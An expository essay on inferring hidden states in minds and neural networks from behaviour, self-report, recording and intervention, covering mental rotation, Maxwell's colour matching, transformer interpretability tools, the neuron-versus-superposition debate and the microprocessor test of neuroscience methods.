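# Inferring hidden states of minds and neural networks from indirect evidence, and where self-report fails

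## Hidden states and the evidence for them

A hidden state is a mental or computational state that observers infer from its effects rather than observe directly. People often make such inferences. When a dog paces beside its bowl, whines when someone opens a cupboard and empties a full dish in a minute, its owner concludes that hunger caused all three behaviors. The time since the dog's last meal is a good clue, but it is not the same as hunger. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that elapsed time leaves out, among other things, how much energy the animal has spent.

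Psychologists, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers (who study what happens inside artificial neural networks) make the same kind of inference with better instruments. They want to know what a person remembers, what a brain region computes, or which rule a network follows when it answers a question. They can rarely check their results against ground truth, the correct answer about a hidden state, known independently of the method being tested. So they need to know what each kind of evidence can support.

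### Four kinds of evidence

Behaviour is what a system does in response to an input, including its errors and the time it takes. Psychologists have inferred invisible processes from behaviour since at least 1868, when Franciscus Donders subtracted one response time from another (Taylor and Taylor, 2020, *Artificial cognition*). If people take longer to press one of two keys according to a light's colour than to press a single key at any light, the difference estimates the time added by telling the colours apart and choosing a key. Behaviour shows what a system can do and which differences in the input affect its response, but many internal arrangements could produce the same behaviour.

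Self-report is a system's own statement about its states or about the causes of its behaviour. A report can be correct for different reasons. A man who says he is angry may be reporting the anger itself, or he may be inferring it from the fact that he just slammed a door, as an observer could. Introspection is self-report, or the process behind it, that depends on the internal state reported and not only on inference from outward evidence. It may give the speaker privileged access, meaning information about his own states that an observer with the same outward evidence lacks. Confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that is made up without access to the real cause. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a classic 1977 paper that people often explain their choices this way. Peter Norvig of Google, in a 2017 interview quoted by Taylor and Taylor, expected the same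 problem in a network trained to explain another network's answers.

Recording means measuring the inside of a system, with electrodes or a scanner for a brain, or by saving the numbers that a neural network computes. A recording can show that an internal state correlates with something, such as an animal's position in a maze, but the rest of the system may not use that information.

In an intervention, researchers change something inside a system and observe whether what follows also changes. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on neuroscience and machine learning, uses L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, to illustrate what intervention adds to correlation. Someone who knew only that the headaches and the relief go together could predict one from the other. Giving a painkiller would stop the headaches without affecting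 the relief, which shows that the headaches were not causing the relief.

### From trained introspection to internal states

Psychology has at times relied on one kind of evidence. Around 1900, laboratories in Germany and the United States trained observers to report the elements of their own experience under controlled conditions. The method led to disagreements it could not settle. Observers in Würzburg reported thoughts that contained no images or sensations. Edward Titchener, who ran the laboratory at Cornell, held that better-trained observers would find faint sensations in the same thoughts. Each side could blame the other's observers, and nobody else could observe the thoughts being reported. *Mental Imagery* describes the same difficulty in Francis Galton's nineteenth-century surveys of mental pictures, because other people can record a report but cannot witness the experience.

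In 1913 John B. Watson proposed that psychology should give up introspection and study behaviour alone. Behaviourism, which explained what people and animals do through links between stimulus and response rather than internal states, was still the dominant school in the 1950s. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) argues that behaviourism gave way in the 1960s because it could not account for how people acquire language, learn concepts, solve problems or hold things in working memory. Psychologists began to explain behaviour by internal states again, but now treated those states as hypotheses that had to predict something measurable. They also went back to using self-report, as one more kind of data. Davies and Khakzar see a similar turn in the study of neural networks. Much early work explained a network's output by identifying the parts of the input that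 mattered most, while later work looks for what the network represents and which steps it carries out.

### Mental rotation and underdetermination

One of the best-known results of the new psychology also shows how much can be inferred from behaviour alone. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing depicted an object made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the drawings showed the same object in different orientations. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other, so that subjects could not tell the objects apart by a distinctive feature. Subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

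For the matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60° per second. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page, although a turn in depth changes the drawing much more. All eight subjects said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain speed.

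*The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argues that behavioural data cannot establish that the brain holds something like a picture and rotates it. A theorist can derive predictions from a representation only after specifying a process that operates on it, so an experiment tests the two together. If the theorist changes the representation and makes a compensating change to the process, the predictions stay the same.

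In a simplified version of Anderson's example, a person sees an R tilted by 60° and has to decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture model, the mind stores a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid by 20° every third of a second. In the list model, it stores a description of the strokes plus a number for the tilt, and subtracts 20 from that number every third of a second.

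| Time | Picture model | List model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | grid shows R at 60° | tilt = 60 |
| 1/3 s | grid shows R at 40° | tilt = 40 |
| 2/3 s | grid shows R at 20° | tilt = 20 |
| 1 s | grid shows R upright; compare with stored R | tilt = 0; compare with stored description |

Both models give the same answer after the same time at every angle. This is an example of underdetermination, in which several different hidden mechanisms fit the same evidence. Gradual turning is an extra assumption in both models. Someone might object that only the list model needs it, since a list could go from 60 to 0 in a single step, but Anderson replied that a computer can also redraw a grid at any angle in a single step.

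The general argument takes only a little notation. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus in the picture model, T the process that transforms one internal state into the next, and D the process that turns a final state into a response. Let f translate every grid into its own list, so that a reverse translation f⁻¹ exists. A list model can then copy the picture model by using

E\* = f·E,  T\* = f·T·f⁻¹,  D\* = D·f⁻¹

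where the operation on the right comes first. T\* turns the list back into a grid, rotates the grid one step and translates the result into a list. If T takes state I₁ to state I₂, then T\* takes f(I₁) to f(I₂), and the two models stay in step all the way to the response. Nothing obliges the list model to take this detour in practice. In the example, the whole of T\* amounts to subtracting 20.

To prove that the copying model can match response times as well as answers, Anderson also had to assume that it can run each step as fast as necessary. He defended this by saying that too little was known about the brain to rule it out. Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and criticised five fallacies in the argument. The assumption about speed looks like the weakest part. Limits on what neurons can compute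 in a third of a second would eliminate some of the copies, but knowledge of those limits would have to come from physiology. This is close to Anderson's own position, which was that his conclusion holds "barring decisive physiological data".

He did not expect such data soon. The best physiological evidence of the time concerned how the two halves of the brain specialize, and a theorist could fit that to either model. He thought parsimony and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one code or several, but not whether a given code is a picture. Recording and intervention are more promising in a system that researchers can open. If the system represents the tilt as a number, a researcher could look for that number, change it from 60 to 20 and see whether the answer comes sooner.

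The subjects' reports do not settle which model is right. Anderson treated them as data to be explained and noted that a program working from lists could be written to produce them. He added that when someone says his mind is swarming with ideas, nobody infers a mental representation of a swarm of bees. The experiment did rule out any model in which all angles take the same time, whatever form of representation it uses. Evidence that refutes one model also refutes every model that makes the same predictions.

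### Whether a measure captures what its name promises

Measurement raises a problem related to the underdetermination of mechanisms. Whenever a hidden quantity has no accepted standard of measurement, researchers have to ask how well a given measure captures it, which Cronbach and Meehl named the measure's construct validity.

Their example is a questionnaire, test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores to predict sweating needs no further justification, but claiming that test X measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly people think while receiving painful shocks. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.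 No single correlation settles the question, so confidence depends on the whole pattern, including whether correlations are absent where the anxiety interpretation predicts none.

A measure can become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then proved more regular than the feeling, and physics explained why, so nobody today would correct a thermometer by touch. Most measurements of neural networks have not reached that stage. When a researcher labels an internal signal "deception" or "uncertainty", the label is an interpretation that needs the same kind of support as the claim that test X measures anxiety.

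### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts how a text continues. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developed the description of what follows that many interpretability researchers now use. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, and every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back:

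new vector = old vector + output of the layer

Because layers add and do not overwrite, a layer near the end can still use what a layer near the beginning contributed.

A typical layer has two parts. The attention part contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head determines which earlier positions are relevant to the current one and what to copy from them. In "Anna thanked Ben because she", a head working at "she" might give most weight to "Anna" and copy information about that name forward. The other part, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

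A language model generates its self-report by this same procedure, one token at a time. The report can depend on something the network computed earlier in the text only if that information reaches the position where the model is generating the report, either through attention or through the words already written.

### Tools for looking inside and for changing things

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that represents an identifiable property, such as the text being in French. One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations as a sum of a few features. The same activations can be broken down in other ways, so the problem of underdetermination applies here too.

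A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In Davies and Khakzar's example, a probe receives the activations for "The cat meows for dinner" word by word and predicts each word's part of speech. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract. A complex probe may partly learn the task itself, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can do little more than weight and add the activations.

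The remaining tools are interventions:

- Ablation removes a component or direction to see what changes, as a lesion does in a brain.
- Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from another run to test their causal effect. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is", save the activations, and insert some of them while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the replaced activations carried information on which the answer depends.
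- Concept injection adds a vector that represents a known concept to a model's activations. To get a vector for the sea, a researcher can average the activations over texts about the sea and subtract the average over other texts. Since the researcher chose the concept, there is something close to ground truth against which to check what the model then reports.

### From presence to organisation

It is easy to claim too much with such tools. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the history of neuroscience with recent work on neural networks and distinguish claims that researchers in both fields have tended to confuse.

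The weakest claim about a hidden state is that information is present in the system, meaning that a probe can recover it. A stronger claim is that the system uses the information, which may be false even when the probe succeeds. To support the stronger claim, a researcher has to link the information to later states or to behaviour, usually by removing or altering it and checking that the expected changes follow.

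The claim that a component does a particular job is stronger still, and showing that an intervention disrupts behaviour does not establish it. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet the bird recovers its song after a while if the region is permanently destroyed. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupted downstream circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerated the region's own contribution. In neural networks, ablating an attention head can instead understate its contribution, because later components sometimes partly compensate. The remedy is to specify in advance which operation the component performs, then test what should change, when, and what should stay the same.

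The most demanding claim describes how the jobs fit together, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with a 2016 experiment on mice. Before a mouse moves, neurons in a motor region on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the coming movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold copies, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore the other, which recording from a single side could not have shown.

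Hu and colleagues describe stages that a researcher may have to revisit. For example, a finding about organisation may show that the researcher started with the wrong unit, such as single neurons when the stable pattern belongs to a whole population. The measuring method also affects the answer at every stage.

### What is easier with a network, and what is harder

Much of this is far more practical in a network than in a brain. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons and eventually loses access to them. An interpretability researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, then return to the same unchanged neurons and run the same input again. Researchers can also read the strength of every connection, and alter one neuron or connection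 while leaving the others alone. Different laboratories can study the identical network.

Researchers have complete access to the inside of a neural network but still do not fully understand how it works. Taylor and Taylor calculate that reading the full list of parameters of some image-recognition networks would take a person more than fifty years. In biology, a full map of a tiny worm's neurons and their connections had already failed to explain by itself how the worm behaves, as *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes. Interventions are also hard to scale up. According to The Transmitter's essay, the number needed to fully explain a network's circuits can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

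Language models also pose a difficulty that rats and worms do not, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly describe their own minds. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* notes that training data contains explanations and that models learn from them. If someone asks a model how it compared two drawings of a rotated object, it may well answer that it imagined turning one until it matched the other. Shepard and Metzler's subjects said this, and fifty years of articles and textbooks have repeated it. The model could give that answer whether or not anything inside it resembles rotation. To count as introspection, the answer would have to change when the internal process changes, in a way that neither the training text nor the question could have supplied.

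## Colour matching: finding three receptors from simple reports

Saying that two patches of colour look the same is about the simplest self-report a person can give. From such reports, nineteenth-century scientists worked out that the human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, roughly a century before anyone measured one.

### Three kinds of light or three kinds of receptor

By the middle of the eighteenth century, artists and printers knew that they could mix any colour they wanted from three pigments. This was hard to reconcile with Isaac Newton's finding that a prism spreads sunlight into a continuous range of colours. As Lee (2008) recounts in *The evolution of concepts of color vision*, several writers concluded that light itself must come in three kinds. In 1801 Thomas Young attributed the number three to the eye instead. He thought it almost impossible that each point of the retina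 could hold a separate detector for every possible colour of light, and suggested that each point had perhaps three.

Each receptor responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others, but its response varies only in strength. A dim light at the wavelength it is most sensitive to can have the same effect on it as a bright light at another wavelength. Two physically different lights will therefore look identical if they produce the same response in each of the three receptors.

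Hermann von Helmholtz rejected Young's theory in 1852 because he found that a mixture of pure red and pure green light looked less vivid than pure yellow. The two should have looked the same under Young's assumption that light of a single wavelength excites one or two kinds of receptor, never all three. James Clerk Maxwell proposed in *Experiments on Colour, as perceived by the Eye, with remarks on Colour-Blindness* (1855) that every wavelength excites all three kinds to some degree. Green light therefore also excites the violet receptor, which makes the mixture paler. Helmholtz adopted the same idea in his 1860 textbook with little credit to Maxwell, and the theory is usually named after Young and Helmholtz. Heesen (2015) argues in *The Young-(Helmholtz)-Maxwell Theory of Color Vision* that Helmholtz probably did not reach the idea independently.

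### Maxwell's spinning top

Maxwell mixed colours on a top with 100 equal divisions around its edge. The procedure took two people:

1. The operator overlaps discs of red, blue and green paper (vermilion, ultramarine and emerald green) so that each shows a chosen share of the circle, then puts smaller discs of black and white on top.
2. When the top spins, the colours blur into a ring of one uniform tint around a grey centre.
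3. The observer, who has not looked at the papers and does not know the proportions, says whether the ring is too red, too blue or too green, and whether the centre is too light or too dark.
4. The operator adjusts the discs and spins again, until the observer cannot tell ring from centre.
5. The operator reads the proportions off the edge.

One match from 6 March 1855 came out as

0.37 red + 0.27 blue + 0.36 green = 0.28 white + 0.72 black

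where the equals sign means "looks the same as". Maxwell then had to show that the result concerned the eye, and that he had not simply produced the same light twice. He repeated some matches by gaslight. With carmine as the red, the blue share needed for a match fell from 22 divisions to 8. Two surfaces that reflected light identically would have gone on matching under any lamp.

Under the same light, two people's equations agreed closely, seldom differing by more than three divisions for the bright colours. The equations could also be combined like ordinary algebraic ones, which allowed a stricter test. Maxwell used two matches to grey to calculate the proportions in which a mixture of yellow, blue and black papers should match a mixture of red and green. He predicted that 39 parts yellow, 22 blue and 39 black would match 58 red and 42 green. The observed match was 39, 21 and 40 against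 59 and 41.

Maxwell, in *On the Theory of Compound Colours* (1860), extended the method to pure light from a prism. He identified his two main observers only as J and K, who were Maxwell and his wife Katherine according to National Museums Scotland. Some colours needed a negative amount of one ingredient, as in u = x + y − z. Since an amount of light cannot be negative, the observer adds z to u and matches that mixture with x + y. With this allowance, any colour can be matched using three others, and Maxwell concluded that the normal eye has "three, and only three, elements of colour".

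### What matching leaves open

In modern notation, a light is a column of numbers s that lists its power at each wavelength. To get a receptor's response, multiply the power at each wavelength by the receptor's sensitivity there and add up the results. If M is a table with one row of sensitivities per receptor, then Ms gives all three responses, and two lights match when

M s₁ = M s₂

The table below uses only four wavelengths and invented sensitivities. Its last two columns give the responses to one unit of green plus one of red, and to one unit of blue plus one of yellow.

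| Receptor | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red | Green + red | Blue + yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original set** | | | | | | |
| long | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| middle | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blended set** | | | | | | |
| long + middle | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| long + short | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| middle + short | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In the original set, both mixtures produce responses of 3, 3 and 1, so they match. Yellow alone produces 3, 3 and 0, so the green and red mixture is a little too pale to match it, as Helmholtz found. Adding blue to the yellow makes them match.

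An observer with the blended set would accept the same match, reject the same mismatch, and agree with the original observer on every other pair of lights. The blended set is AM, where A is the invertible 3-by-3 matrix that adds the original rows in pairs. If M s₁ = M s₂, then multiplying both sides by A gives AM s₁ = AM s₂, and multiplying by A⁻¹ reverses the step. The same argument works for any invertible A, so matching determines the three-dimensional space of weighted sums of the three sensitivity curves, but not which three curves in that space belong to receptors. Ruling out negative sensitivities narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because neither set in the table has any.

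This underdetermination affected a dispute over how the eye encodes colour. Ewald Hering proposed that the eye compares red with green, blue with yellow and black with white. If those comparisons are sums and differences of three receptor responses, they amount to another choice of A, and colour matches cannot distinguish his theory from the three-receptor theory. Physiologists later found neurons that make comparisons of this kind at a later stage than the receptors, although Lee notes that these do not exactly match Hering's pairs.

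Matching also does not show where the limit of three arises. An eye with four kinds of receptor would produce the same sort of data if the receptors' signals had to pass through three channels on the way to the brain.

### What colour-blind observers added

A person who lacks one kind of receptor accepts all the matches that other people accept, and some that they reject. In the table, one unit of yellow and three units of red both produce 3 in the middle receptor and 0 in the short one. They differ only in the long receptor, where the yellow produces 3 and the red produces 6, so someone without that receptor will say that they match.

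The blended set cannot explain this match. Its responses are 6, 3 and 3 to the yellow light and 9, 6 and 3 to the red. Two of the three responses differ, so an observer missing any one of these receptors could still tell the lights apart. One report from a colour-blind observer therefore rules out a set of receptors that no number of matches by normal observers could rule out.

To recover all three curves (apart from their overall heights), a researcher needs three groups of observers, each missing a different receptor. People without the long receptor reveal the space spanned by the middle and short curves, and people without the middle receptor reveal the space spanned by the long and short curves. The short curve is the only one in both spaces. Comparing the other pairs of groups gives the other two curves in the same way.

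In 1855 Maxwell worked out which sensation his colour-blind subjects lacked. In 1860 he wrote that the only existing data on the primary colours came from comparing colour-blind people's colour-matching equations with those of people with normal vision.

Arthur König and Conrad Dieterici later used this approach to estimate curves that Lee considers quite good by modern standards. Their long- and middle-wavelength curves peaked only about 25 nanometres apart. Helmholtz had drawn his curves without direct evidence, and they were much less accurate. The method assumes that a colour-blind person lacks one type of receptor and that the other two are normal. About 8% of white men have some red-green deficiency, but only about 3% lack a receptor type altogether. Colour matching can check the assumption, because a person with an altered receptor will reject some matches that normal observers accept.

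In 1964 two American teams measured how much light single cones, the receptor cells for colour, absorbed at different wavelengths. They found three types of cone with broad, overlapping absorption curves. In 1986 Jeremy Nathans and colleagues identified the genes for the three pigments and found that men with red-green colour blindness had missing or altered genes on the X chromosome. These methods did not rely on anyone's report of a colour, and they showed that the limit of three comes from the receptors.

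Genetics also corrected an inference from a famous self-report. The chemist John Dalton described his own colour blindness in detail and attributed it to tinted fluid in his eyes. After he died in 1844, a doctor cut a hole in the back of one eye, looked through it and saw no distortion of colour. Later scientists inferred from Dalton's description that he had lacked the long-wavelength receptor, but DNA from the preserved remains of his eyes indicates that he lacked the middle-wavelength receptor instead.

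### Brindley's two classes of report

Dalton's careful reports described what colours looked like to him. The physiologist Giles Brindley explained in 1960 why that kind of report is harder to use than a report that two colours match. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) sets out his reasoning. If two stimuli produce physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person's reports about them must be indistinguishable too. So if someone can reliably tell two lights apart, the signals must differ somewhere.

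Brindley used "Class A" for reports about whether a person can tell two stimuli apart, and "Class B" for all other reports, such as how yellow a light looks, where blue ends and green begins, or whether a line in an illusion seems longer than its neighbour. Class B reports can be sincere, but no rule as clear as the one for Class A connects them to nerve activity.

Class A reports are also easier to check. An experimenter who knows whether two lights differ can check whether the observer's answers are more accurate than chance. One informal criterion for a Class A task is whether a pigeon could learn it. An experimenter can use rewards to train a pigeon to peck at the longer of two lines, but this training can't show whether an illusion makes one line look longer to the pigeon.

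Class B reports can be biased by how a person chooses to answer when unsure. Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment in which observers judged whether the middle one of three blobs lay above or below the line through the other two. On some trials, they were told to answer "up" when in doubt. Their average judgement shifted, but they could detect differences in position as finely as before, so a shift of this size would look the same in the data as a real illusion.

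Lights that produce identical receptor signals always match, but lights can also match when their receptor signals differ. For example, people who have lost colour vision through brain damage can have normal cones and still fail to tell colours apart. Inferring receptors from matches therefore required a further hypothesis, which is why the measurements of single cones mattered.

### Rotating a neural network

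Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, and they still face the ambiguity that the matrix A created for colour. Suppose that a layer of a transformer reads the residual stream, a vector x, through weights W_in and writes to it through weights W_out. Now choose any rotation R and replace

x by Rx,  W_in by W_in R⁻¹,  W_out by R W_out

The layer now receives W_in R⁻¹Rx, which equals W_in x, as before. If the researcher makes the same change to all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, including those at the beginning and end of the network, the model gives every token the same probability as before. The model's behaviour is therefore no reason to treat, for example, the 412th number in the residual stream as a meaningful quantity.

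Most transformers normalise the residual vector by rescaling it before a layer reads it. Rotation is compatible with dividing by the vector's length because it preserves that length, but a general invertible A does not. Many models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, and some subtract the average of all the coordinates. Both steps depend on particular axes, so the researcher has to absorb them into the neighbouring weights before rotating.

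Neurons in the multilayer perceptron are different, because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own input. A simple version turns negative numbers into zero, so two neurons with inputs (1, −1) produce (1, 0). If a researcher first rotates the inputs by 45°, they become (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The nonlinearity therefore distinguishes the neurons' own axes from other axes, somewhat as colour-blind observers helped identify particular receptors. However, each axis does not necessarily correspond to a concept a person would recognise.

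### Neurons or learned features

For several years most interpretability researchers thought that it usually did not. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. A famous one in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores them along overlapping directions. On this view single neurons are the wrong unit, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which write an activation vector as

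x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction that represents a feature, each a measures how strongly that feature is present, and all but a few of the a's are zero.

Many sets of directions can reconstruct the same network activity. Suppose a network has one direction for French text and another for questions. A sparse autoencoder could describe a French question as the sum of two features. A larger one could give French questions their own feature and reconstruct the vector just as well with one feature instead of two. The preference for few features would favour the second description even if the network computes with the first. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also report that individual features may vary between separately trained autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupy are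 reproducible. As in colour matching, the space is better established than the axes within it.

In 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. The argument reached a wider audience in October, when Nick Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars had apparently been responding to a V shape they shared, according to a summary of an MIT Technology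 Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to a gradual expansion, during training, of what a neuron detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

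The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds to the Titanic and also to other voyages has one job or two, depending on how finely the researcher divides topics and how many weak activations count. This is a problem of construct validity, which a more precise percentage would not solve. *Media Monitor* reports stronger criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford, who thought the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

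Predictions and interventions are better evidence than a count of jobs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a companion paper from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, an explanation of a single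 prediction may get longer as models grow.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It seems to mix religion with computer security if judged only by its inputs, but its output has a single function. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though generally ones that represented related concepts.

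These results make neurons a much more reasonable place to start than they seemed in 2023, and finding them does not require training a second network. However, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

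Other researchers still assume superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat neurons as polysemantic and argue that even perfect features would interfere with one another when they pass through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not among the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. That view would be consistent with much of the evidence on both sides. If she is right, readable neurons would not make the residual stream readable along any particular axes.

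## Testing the methods where the answer is known: a chip, a dead fish and random networks

Disputes like the one over neurons and learned features are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct answer for a language model. Researchers can partly get around this by testing a method on a system they understand, where it should find the known mechanism, or on one they know lacks the mechanism, where it should find nothing. Neuroscientists have done both, using a computer chip for the first test and a dead salmon for the second. Interpretability researchers can use a network with random weights in place of the salmon.

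### Three games on one chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. A simulation based on this wiring can run the original video games and shows the state of every transistor at every moment, a more complete record than anyone can get from a human brain.

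Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that turn other parts of the chip on or off, and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce a description like this.

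The three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play, so each run covered only ten seconds of simulated time, as the game started up.

They first analyzed the chip's wiring with an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections. It found several types of transistor in one region of the chip, some of which matched real differences in function. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the sorting did not show what the region computes.

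For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The rest, about 45% of the transistors, stopped none.

A transistor is part of something like an adder, which every program uses, but someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that a few dozen of those 186 were specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. If Donkey Kong uses that carry before its first frame and the other games don't, only Donkey Kong will fail without the transistor. The list of 186 therefore depends on what each program happened to calculate while starting up, and Jonas and Kording doubted that it would generalise to other games.

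Jonas and Kording next looked for tuning, which in neuroscience means that a neuron fires more for some stimuli than for others. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clear peak at one brightness. None of the five they displayed is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the computation changed from one stage of the game to the next.

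Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated them as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have taken the same pattern in real neurons as a clue to how the neurons interact, but in the chip it comes from very simple interactions. Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip, the counterpart of a brain scan, showed rhythms with a different frequency in each region, but these were by-products of the computation.

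Granger causality is a method that tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity. It correctly identified the registers' influence on the accumulator, the register where results of arithmetic are stored. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

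Dimensionality reduction summarises many signals with a few. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the switch between reading and writing memory. These were the most accurate results in the study, since the chip does depend on those signals, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable components, and someone who didn't know the answer could just as easily do the same.

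The experiments missed how the chip works partly because running a game uses nearly all of its circuits at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, lesions would have revealed which parts perform it. The analyses also did not account for the hierarchy of transistors, gates and adders. Nobody was looking for an adder, but a researcher who suspected there was one could have controlled the inputs to a small region and checked whether the output was their sum.

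Results from a chip may not generalise to brains. Brains evolved, they are noisy and massively parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Tuning may also be more informative in brains if their areas are more specialised than parts of a chip. Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other, but argued that many of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of transistor, no randomness and no part that an experimenter can't reach.

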